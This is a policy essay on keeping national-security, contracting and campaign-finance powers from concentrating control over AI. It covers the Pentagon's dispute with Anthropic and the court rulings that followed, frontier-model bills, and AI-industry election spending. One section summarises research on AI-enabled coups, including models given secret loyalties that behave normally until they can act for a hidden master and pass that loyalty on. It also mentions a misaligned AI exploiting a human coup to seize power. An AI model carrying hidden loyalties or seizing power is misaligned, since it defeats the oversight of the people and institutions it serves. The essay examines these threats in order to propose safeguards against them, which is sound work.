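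The security evidence justifies keeping Chinese models out of military and intelligence work, federal systems that hold sensitive data, and the controls of power grids and water systems. It also justifies requiring companies to disclose which models their products contain, including American ones, because those can have hidden behaviour too. It doesn't yet justify banning ordinary businesses from running Chinese models on their own servers.

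The United States should support an American alternative to Chinese open models before restricting them more widely. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Congress was already advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Who receives the support matters as much as its size, because the strongest American open model in December came from Amazon, and a programme that rewarded the best existing model could give public money to one of the four companies that dominate data centres. Granting compute to universities and smaller developers, on condition that they release their models' weights, would replace some of the competition that a restriction on Chinese models removes.

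## Keeping security powers from concentrating power in government

National-security law can let officials decide whether an AI company may export, take foreign money or keep its largest customers. An official with that power can also ask for something in return, such as unrestricted use of the company's best model. If every frontier developer gives in, the executive branch gains control of the most capable AI without owning it or needing a new law.

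### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a small group could use advanced AI to seize a state, even an established democracy. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. The likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects. Three developments would help them:

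- An institution's leader replaces staff with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
- Someone with access to training gives a model a secret loyalty. The model behaves normally until it can act for its real master, and 80,000 Hours adds that it could pass the loyalty on to the models it helps to build.
- A few officials or executives keep superhuman capabilities to themselves.

The interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three routes to power. Plotters could subvert armed forces that already rely on AI, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances, which Davidson calls autocratisation. The last route matters most for security law because a leader could take many of the steps under existing statutes.

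Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share frontier systems with several other parties. They also want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee frontier projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

The last safeguard depends on how an agency combines the systems. Suppose each of three suppliers has an independent 5% chance of delivering a model with a hidden loyalty. If all three models must approve an action, the chance that all are compromised is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If any one of them can act alone, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, which is worse than the 5% risk with a single supplier.

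The main objection to concerns about AI-enabled coups is that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, and that armies will probably be cautious about autonomous weapons. 80,000 Hours replies that rivalry between great powers could push armies to deploy these weapons hastily, and that a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading other forces not to intervene. The case for concern also assumes that the plotters' AI is much better than everyone else's, which is less likely while several developers have similarly capable systems.

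Another objection is that the safeguards have drawbacks. Sharing frontier systems widely prevents exclusive access but gives dangerous capabilities to more people, and closer oversight gives officials more control. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* also argues that a human coup could make it easier for a misaligned AI to take power itself, because the plotters would have to trust their AI and few people would be left to check it.

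This suggests that security laws should leave some people and companies able to refuse, though it doesn't show that such a coup is likely. In 2026 an American court had to decide whether a company's refusal was a security risk.

### The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon did not at first treat these terms as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

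That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law does not address. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

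Each side had a reasonable worry about concentrated power. Hegseth did not want an unelected company to be able to veto military operations. Anthropic's two restrictions covered uses that could help a government control its own people, and such uses may be lawful only because Congress has not considered them. The Pentagon could simply have switched suppliers, and Amodei had offered to help.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the most it could earn from the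 two-year agreement, so by refusing it risked losing far more than one customer's business.

### Two designations, two rulings

On March 3 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, which restrict a supplier's use in government work in different ways.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
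| What the agency can do | Keep the supplier out of the Pentagon's national-security systems | Bar the supplier from the agency's contracts and subcontracts |
| What it must do first | Consult officials, find in writing that nothing less intrusive would work, and explain this to Congress | Notify the supplier and hear its response, unless the matter is urgent, and make a similar written finding |
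| Which court decided | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down on August 27, 2026 | Upheld on September 25, 2026 |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing and misused section 3252. The government's only written rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic. He wrote it one business day after Hegseth had announced the outcome. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from a different official, the under secretary for intelligence.

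According to the memo, Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later abandoned this argument because Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Government lawyers argued instead that the company might sabotage a future version, although the Pentagon tests each version before using it. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. Lin found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his authority, and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

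The D.C. Circuit saw a greater risk in the product itself. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work as needed.

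According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean only skilful control, so it considered what Anthropic did, regardless of motive. The text of section 4713 gives this reading some support, because it covers "any person" and applies "maliciously" to only one of the acts it lists.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception, and that the majority had turned an open contract term into a form of manipulation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argues that Congress's statements about the threat are a better guide than a dictionary. CCIA represents technology companies, so it has an interest in a narrow reading. Still, Henderson's interpretation fits a law that lists sabotage first, and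 it would leave the Pentagon free to reject a contract it dislikes.

The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument that Anthropic had long campaigned for limits on AI without suffering for it. The Pentagon acted only when the company rejected a contract term, so the majority found that the dispute was about the contract. Henderson did not decide this question. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same events, because the punishment came a day after Amodei's public refusal.

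The timing can't settle this, because Amodei rejected the term and publicly criticised it in the same statement. Michael's memo is better evidence, and it supports Lin, because it lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The majority's account is a much better explanation of the Pentagon's decision to drop Claude than of Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor.

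The evidence about Claude's restrictions is also weaker than it appears. The government told Lin that Claude had refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. In the version for national-security users, the two disputed limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

The government's best argument was about future risk. Its lawyer warned in May of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". But the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other models of this kind. Unpredictability is therefore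 a reason to test every supplier's models and keep an alternative ready.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former defence secretary Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted on November 20, with the petition apparently still pending, that the court would rehear the case. The full court has reversed three major panel rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

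If the September ruling stands, it could weaken one safeguard against coups. A developer might train its models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and an agency could describe that refusal as a restriction that makes the product unreliable. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, and a court might protect a refusal to break the law. But during a constitutional crisis, the government's lawyers would probably be the first to decide what was lawful.

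A company's refusal is also a weak protection when a competitor will accept the same contract. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon around the time Hegseth cut ties with Anthropic. Congress should therefore write limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, so they bind every agency and don't depend on which company wins a contract.

### Compulsory orders, public shareholdings and informal requests

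The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use, dates from the Korean War. Besides allowing voluntary agreements between companies, it lets the President require a company to accept defence orders and fill them before other orders. In 2020 President Trump invoked it to make General Motors produce ventilators.

It is unclear whether the Act could have forced Anthropic to drop its restrictions. Commerce Department rules generally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier doesn't supply the product. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term. The government could have replied that it wanted the same model under a different contract, and that the President's powers under the Act are wider than the department's rules. Hegseth chose the designation instead, so neither court had to decide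 the question. Lin did point out that the threat to use the Act contradicted the designation, because a company can hardly be both essential to national security and a danger to it.

A president also needs a legal basis for taking control of a company. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it. Requiring a company to report information is less dangerous than requiring it to supply its product. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety-test results, which gave officials information about powerful models but no control over them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

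Government shareholdings create a longer relationship with a company. On August 7, 2025, Trump demanded that the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel resign. Two weeks later, Intel agreed to give the government about 10% of its shares in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won but not yet received. The government took no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

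The government's stake in Intel lets taxpayers share in any recovery, and its formal rights are modest. But the government also buys Intel's chips, licenses its exports and regulates its competitors. If officials make a decision that adds $10 billion to Intel's value at a competitor's expense, the stake gains about $1 billion. A similar stake in a frontier developer would make an administration part-owner of a company whose models it is supposed to judge. If the government wants a share of AI profits, an independent fund with no vote would give officials less influence over the company.

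The conflict of interest is worse when the government earns money from the exports it licenses. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, in return for export licences. Trump later announced that the government would take 25% on sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export-control statute forbids charging for licence applications. In January 2026 the administration instead imposed a 25% import tariff, which it could collect when chips made in Taiwan entered the United States for testing on their way to China. The tariff would raise $5 billion on $20 billion of sales, and an official who thought the sales were dangerous would have to recommend giving up that money.

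An informal request gives a court even less to examine. In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public.

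On December 5 the companies published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop attacks, but they did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

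The NSA had a good reason to ask, because careless publication could expose banks and hospitals before they could change their systems. But the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, and a small team reporting to it could give it early knowledge of weaknesses in systems that everyone else still depends on. In 1981 an academic study group recommended a milder arrangement, in which cryptographers would voluntarily show papers to the NSA before publication and could ignore its advice. A company may feel less free to ignore such advice if it has just seen a rival lose its defence business.

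### Three bills to block dangerous models

Congress is considering whether to give the government formal power over frontier models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so states would keep some independent authority.

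The last column below gives the usual route to court review under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary or unauthorised agency decisions. This route is inferred from general law, and Congress could write a different one into any of the bills.

| Proposal | What the government could block | Evidence | Usual appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | A dangerous model | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Ask a federal court to overturn the block |
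| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Any advanced model it has not approved for release | Evaluations before release | Challenge a refusal or an unreasonable delay while the model stays unreleased |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | A dangerous model, or growth in capabilities above a set pace | Evaluations and the findings of government evaluators inside companies | Ask a federal court to overturn the block or the limit |

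MONITOR would give officials the most leverage over an individual company, because they could stop a release by doing nothing. It would also be the most useful against a truly dangerous open-weight model, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded it. A deadline would preserve most of that benefit. If the regulator had not decided within 60 days, for example, it would have to ask a judge for more time or let the release go ahead.

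FRONTIER intervenes less, but without binding standards a company might not know in advance what would make its model too dangerous, and a court would find it harder to tell a safety decision from a political one. The SAFE AI draft would give the government better evidence, though evaluators inside a company would also learn its secrets. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which restrains companies through the courts without giving officials new discretion.

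All three bills would give more power to the Commerce Department, which already licenses chip exports and holds the government's Intel shares. Under these bills, it would also decide whether a model was too dangerous. Congress should at least require separate staff for the three jobs and forbid those staff to trade a decision in one job for a concession in another.

### Tests for a sound security power

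The following tests would apply equally to a supplier ban, a compulsory order and a block on a model. The numbers are judgements.

| Test | What the law should require | What it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | A list of risks that justify the power, and a finding that one of them applies | Using a law against sabotage to win a contract dispute |
| Published reasons | The evidence and the milder options considered, with secrets removed | Unexplained claims that nothing less would work |
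| Court review | A judge who can examine the facts and suspend the order | Penalties that ruin a company before anyone checks them |
| Expiry date | An end after 180 days unless officials renew the order on current evidence | Permanent bans based on models that are no longer in use |
| Reports to the legislature | A list of orders, formal threats, requests and shareholdings | Pressure that works without ever becoming an order |
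| More than one supplier | At least two tested suppliers for each critical use | A government that depends on one company, or a company that can secretly control its systems |

Court review and expiry dates deserve priority over reports to Congress, which are useful only if someone reads them and objects. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees about the section 3252 designation. The law requires a discussion of milder measures, but none of the letters included one, and Congress did not ask for more information. The supplier test depends partly on competition law, because an agency can't choose between independent developers if mergers or exclusive contracts have left only one.

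### The case for secrecy and speed

If intelligence officers learned that a foreign government had planted a hidden function in a model that helps aim missiles, notifying the supplier and waiting a month for its reply would give the attacker time to use the function. Publishing the evidence could expose the source. Judges also know less than generals about military systems. In April the D.C. Circuit gave a similar reason for refusing to suspend the Anthropic designation, citing "an active military conflict", according to the news site MeriTalk.

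These are good reasons to let officials act first, but they should still have to justify the decision afterwards. Section 4713 allows an agency to delay notice in an urgent case, and then requires notice "as soon as practicable". Anthropic (2026) says in its appeal brief that it did not receive the determination dated March 3 until March 19. A fixed deadline would be safer. An emergency order could take effect at once, go to a judge within seven days and lapse after 30 unless the agency had notified the supplier and heard its reply.

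Courts can also act faster than defenders of executive discretion suggest. Anthropic sued in California on March 9, and Lin issued a preliminary injunction 17 days later, though she didn't issue her final ruling until August.

Secrecy is harder to reconcile with fairness, because a company can't rebut evidence it hasn't seen. Judges can read classified material in private. Lin cited rulings that generally entitle even groups facing designation as foreign terrorist organisations to advance notice and the unclassified evidence. Secret evidence should therefore support a temporary order more readily than a permanent one. In Anthropic's case the government had little need for secrecy, since it filed the entire record of its section 3252 decision on the court's public docket.

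## Limiting AI money in elections and party funding

Election money gives the owners of AI companies leverage over officials, because they can pay to defeat the politicians who regulate them. In the 2026 midterm elections, two networks linked to rival AI developers spent more than $60 million on races for Congress, and American contribution limits applied to almost none of it.

### What American law can limit

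Under *Buckley v. Valeo*, Congress may cap contributions but not independent expenditures. The Supreme Court treated independent spending as the spender's own speech and thought it less likely than contributions to corrupt because the candidate has no say in it.

*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) gave corporations and unions the same right as individuals to spend money on elections independently of candidates. Two months later, a federal appeals court reasoned in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that if independent spending does not corrupt, neither does giving money to a group that only spends independently. That ruling led to super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on independent expenditures but may not give to candidates. The government did not ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling.

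In practice, super PACs are also not fully independent of campaigns. The law bars a campaign from consulting a super PAC about an advertisement, but the campaign can post its preferred message and footage on a public web page for the super PAC to copy.

### The ruling on party spending

The Supreme Court's *National Republican Senatorial Committee et al. v. Federal Election Commission et al* (2026), decided six to three on June 30, also removed the caps that federal law had placed since 1974 on what a party could spend in coordination with its own candidates. The 2026 cap for a national party committee was at most $130,600 for a House candidate and about $4.1 million for a Senate candidate in the largest state. The Court had upheld these caps in 2001. By 2026 the government agreed with the Republican challengers, so the justices appointed an outside lawyer to defend the law.

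Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that Congress may restrict campaign money only to prevent the exchange of "dollars for political favors", or the appearance of it, and that influence, access and gratitude do not count as corruption. The caps could therefore be justified only as a way to stop donors from using a party to get around the limit on gifts to a candidate. Kavanaugh thought the limit itself, public disclosure and the earmarking rule already did this. The earmarking rule treats money that a donor directs to a candidate through a party as a gift to that candidate. He added that most states let parties coordinate freely and that no evidence of such corruption had emerged there.

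Justice Elena Kagan's dissent explains how a donor could get around the limit without breaking the earmarking rule. A candidate forms a joint fundraising committee with the national party and the 50 state parties. One donor may then write a single cheque for the sum of the separate limits:

- 50 × $10,000 (state parties) + $44,300 (national party) + $7,000 (candidate) = $551,300

The state parties usually pass their shares to the national party, often within a day or two. Before the ruling, the national party could spend little of that money on the candidate's own bills. Now it can pay all of them, including rent and catering, so a donor can in effect give a candidate nearly 80 times the $7,000 limit. The donor never has to say where the money should go, and disclosure reveals the donation but not any promise the candidate made in return.

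Kagan's argument is stronger. Kavanaugh replied that earmarking rules would catch a donor who directed the money, but the donor in Kagan's example gives no directions. The states' experience partly supports Kavanaugh, though corrupt bargains are hard to detect and few people look for them. Kavanaugh also argued that parties had lost ground to outside groups, because PACs raised $15.7 billion in the 2024 cycle and parties $2.7 billion. The PAC figure exaggerates the gap, since it includes small donations that platforms such as ActBlue forward to candidates and parties.

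| Type of money | Federal limit after June 30, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Individual to a candidate | $3,500 per election |
| Individual to a national party committee | $44,300 a year |
| Individual to a state party | $10,000 a year |
| Party's direct gift to a candidate | Generally $5,000 per election |
| Corporation to a candidate | Banned |
| Outside group's spending in coordination with a candidate | Counts as a contribution, so the limits above apply |
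| Party's spending in coordination with its candidate | None |
| Independent expenditure by anyone entitled to make one | None |
| Gift to a super PAC | None, apart from bans on federal contractors and foreign nationals |

The majority said it was not ruling on the limit on coordinated spending by outside groups, and Kagan hinted that the Court could strike that limit down next. If it did, a super PAC could pay a candidate's bills directly.

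The party route adds little for the largest AI donors, some of whom gave a super PAC $25 million each, about 45 times Kagan's figure. It matters more for the many executives and early employees who are rich but not billionaires. If a hundred of them gave the maximum, they would supply about $55 million. A candidate may also ask a donor in person for the maximum party contribution, whereas federal rules let a candidate ask a donor for only $5,000 for a super PAC.

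### Two networks and their donors

Leading the Future, a super PAC network started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state AI laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page from the researcher Molly White's tracker of election money, describes a lead super PAC that funds one arm for Democrats (Think Big) and another for Republicans (American Mission). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. The four supplied about 93% of the $80.8 million the network reported raising.

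Public First started a few months later to oppose it and supports stronger safeguards. It also has a Democratic arm (Jobs and Democracy) and a Republican arm (Defending Our Values). Its main known backer is Anthropic, which gave $20 million to an affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action, in February 2026. White told NPR that the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic", according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station.

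Meta separately funded super PACs concerned with AI policy in Texas and California, and joined Google in backing another, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI-linked super PACs had spent over $2.8 million on at least seven Texas candidates. The groups used generic names and ran ads that did not mention AI, so voters had little chance of learning about the AI link from them.

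### Why the totals conflict

Published totals for AI election money vary widely. The advocacy group Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) counted over $237 million raised by June. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reported over $200 million for the two main groups, while Jenkins's *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026) gave $107 million in August. After the election, Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reported White's count of $79 million spent across 68 House and Senate seats. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) covered only the two networks. Two pages from the publication Transformer's campaign-finance tracker, *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), cover only Public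 First's Democratic and Republican arms.

| Source | Raised | Spent | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Oversight Project, June 12 | Over $237 million | Over $54 million | 17 committees, from tax and other public records as well as Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings |
| CNBC, July 9 | Over $200 million | At least $44 million | The two main groups; they supplied the first figure themselves |
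| Jenkins, August 16 | $107 million | $55.5 million | AI-focused PACs in federal races |
| The Intercept, October 30 | Not given | $59.2 million | The two networks: $50.7 million in primaries, $8.5 million in the general election |
| Stan, November 5 | Not given | $79 million | All the AI super PACs that White tracks |
| Citation Needed, latest filings | $80.8 million | $37.6 million | Leading the Future's network |
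| Transformer, December 1 | $29.2 million by September 30 | $26.4 million | Public First's two party arms |

The spending figures agree when they cover the same dates and groups. The last two rows total $64 million, which is The Intercept's $59.2 million plus some late spending. The remaining $15 million of White's $79 million would then come from other AI committees.

The fundraising figures are harder to reconcile because the largest come from announcements. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) noted that Leading the Future claimed to have raised over $125 million when its filings for 2025 showed $50.1 million. By April the network and its affiliates claimed over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That is about $60 million more than FEC records show even now. Some of the difference may be pledges, and some may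 be gifts to the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. The best single figure for money that reached federal races is $79 million, less than 0.5% of the $16 billion or more that all campaigns raised for the midterms.

### New York, South Carolina and the safe seats

The largest contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's main AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) put the two networks' total at $21.3 million, slightly less than the sum of those figures, perhaps because it excludes some allied groups.

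Leading the Future defeated its target, Bores, but the seat will go to another supporter of AI safety. Public First spent nearly twice as much and lost. According to *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026), Bores gained support after the attacks began, so it isn't clear that they hurt him at all. All of Leading the Future's reported spending against candidates, 22% of its total, went on this race.

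Both networks then mostly avoided close general elections. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and linked this to public anger over data centres and jobs. The main exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where two of Leading the Future's super PACs spent $4.8 million ($5.2 million in later filings) on the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. In the closest races, most Republicans whom either network supported lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites.

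When candidates who received AI money win safe seats, their victories are little evidence that the money influenced the outcome. Citation Needed's *Elections* lists 20 candidates who took direct contributions from AI companies' committees and executives in races without AI super PAC money. Eleven won, all in seats that the Cook Political Report had rated solid or likely for their party. The three who lost in November were Republicans in seats rated as toss-ups or as leaning or likely Democratic. The ratings predicted these results well without any information about AI money.

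### What the results show

The defeats fit earlier research on campaign spending. In 1994 the economist Steven Levitt compared House candidates who faced each other more than once, which keeps candidate quality roughly constant, and estimated that an extra $100,000 of spending, in 1990 dollars, gained a candidate at most a third of a percentage point of the vote. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that the average persuasive effect of campaign contact in general elections was zero. They found larger effects in primaries, where voters can't choose by party label, so the AI groups were probably right to concentrate there.

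A group can influence legislators without winning many elections. The economists Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan showed in 2013 how a group can change a politician's behaviour by threatening to fund an opponent. Suppose a group threatens to spend $8 million against any legislator who sponsors strict AI rules. If 100 legislators want to sponsor such rules and 99 are deterred, public records will show the money spent against the one who went ahead, but not the threat's effect on the other 99.

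Crypto companies seemed to show in 2024 that election spending can help an industry get the laws it wants. Their super PAC network, Fairshake, spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry, and Brown lost. He might well have lost anyway, since he lost by less than four points in a state that Donald Trump won by eleven. In July 2025, Congress passed the law the industry wanted on stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the dollar), with many Democrats voting for it. Fairshake still had $146.3 million, according to an undated count by Citation Needed for the 2026 cycle, so it could keep threatening opponents without spending much. Leading the Future, a pro-AI super PAC network, copied Fairshake's structure and shares a strategist with it.

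This strategy is harder to use on AI because voters already have strong opinions about it. Few people in Ohio would have voted for Brown because crypto companies attacked him, but Bores could present the attacks on him as proof that he stood up to the AI industry. Doug Fiefia attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the Utah state senate and won, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that supports AI regulation, said in Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* that politicians no longer seemed very afraid of Leading the Future. Calvin has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI's Sam Altman also said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

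The threat has probably weakened but not disappeared. Members of Congress have since proposed three strong AI bills, but only one has a Republican supporter. The lack of Republican support may reflect loyalty to the White House as much as fear of super PACs. A better test would check whether legislators with serious primary challengers are less likely to sponsor or vote for AI rules than similar colleagues without them.

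Sledge suggests that the money donors spend in safe seats may also buy "a few friends in Congress" who can stop a bill. An experiment by Kalla and Broockman supports the idea that money buys attention. An activist group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings, and senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when the group said the attendees were donors. Under the Supreme Court's definition, such access isn't corruption, so Congress can't use this finding to justify a limit.

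### Money without a name

Public First supports transparency in AI but discloses less than its rival about who pays for its campaigns. By September 30, its nonprofit, which doesn't have to name its donors, had given about $23.3 million to the two party arms, roughly 80% of what they raised. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that Anthropic's gift could not be used to influence federal elections. The $23.3 million should therefore have come from other donors, though Anthropic's money could have helped indirectly by paying for research and staff that the nonprofit would otherwise have funded from unrestricted gifts.

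A donor can also give through a company, and Delaware is a convenient place to form one because it does not publish the names of companies' owners. In 2011 a Delaware company called W Spann LLC gave $1 million to a super PAC supporting Mitt Romney and dissolved within months. Two watchdog groups, the Campaign Legal Center and Democracy 21, complained to the FEC that someone had illegally made a contribution in another's name. Edward Conard, a former colleague of Romney's, then said the money was his. The FEC needs four votes to open an investigation, and in 2016 its commissioners split three to three, so the case ended without a penalty. An AI investor could use the same method today, and voters might not learn the investor's name until long after the election, if at all.

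### Britain and France

British law mainly limits spending. At the 2024 general election, a party could spend £54,010 for each constituency it contested, or about £34 million if it stood everywhere in Great Britain. A registered outside group could spend about £17,500 on campaigning aimed at one constituency, whereas Leading the Future spent roughly 350 times that much against Bores.

Britain has no general limit on political donations. In 2025 Christopher Harborne, a crypto investor who lives in Thailand, gave £9 million to the party Reform UK. The government's Representation of the People Bill, introduced in February 2026, would tie a company's donations to its real business in Britain, make parties check where large gifts come from, and raise the Electoral Commission's maximum fine from £20,000 to £500,000. In March the government also promised to cap gifts from British voters living abroad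 at £100,000 a year. These changes would make it harder to donate through a shell company, but an AI company with large British sales could still give a party millions of pounds.

In France, a person may give at most €7,500 a year to parties and €4,600 to candidates in an election, and companies may give nothing. The state also caps candidates' spending and reimburses those who win at least 5% of the vote, up to 47.5% of the cap. Under such rules, the Brockmans together could have given parties at most €15,000 a year.

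The French system has its own problems. Donors can deduct 66% of a gift from their income tax, so a €7,500 gift costs a rich person €2,550, while someone too poor to pay income tax gets no reduction. Enforcement can also be slow. Nicolas Sarkozy's 2012 presidential campaign spent almost twice its €22.5 million cap, and France's highest criminal court upheld his conviction only in November 2025. The limits also do not stop a billionaire from buying a television channel.

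### Reforms and free-speech objections

| Reform | What it would have changed in 2026 | Legal risk in the US | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster disclosure | Voters would have seen late donors before voting | Low | The donor on record may be a nonprofit or a shell company |
| Tracing original donors | Public First Action and Build American AI would have had to name the people behind their election money | Moderate | Some donors may fear retaliation |
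| Public funding | Candidates would have needed fewer large donors | Low if candidates can refuse it | Super PACs can still outspend it |
| Cap on gifts to super PACs | At $5,000 each, Leading the Future's four largest donors would have given $20,000 instead of $75 million | High | Billionaires can buy advertisements themselves |
| Constitutional amendment | Congress could have limited all election spending | None once ratified | It needs two-thirds of both houses and 38 states |

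Faster disclosure is the easiest reform to achieve. Super PACs must report large expenditures within a day or two, but they name their donors only in periodic reports. A committee that received money after October 14 did not have to identify the donor until December 3, a month after the election. Building the Future, a pro-data-centre super PAC in Leading the Future's network, began advertising in mid-October and spent $2.5 million. A rule requiring super PACs to report gifts above $10,000 within 48 hours would close this gap and add little work, since the committees already keep the records.

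Tracing donations to their original source would reveal more about who funds campaigns. Under a law that Arizona voters approved in 2022, groups that spend heavily on state campaigns must name the original source of gifts above $5,000, even if the money passed through several organisations. They must first give donors 21 days to keep their money out of campaigns. A similar federal law would have covered most of Public First's election money.

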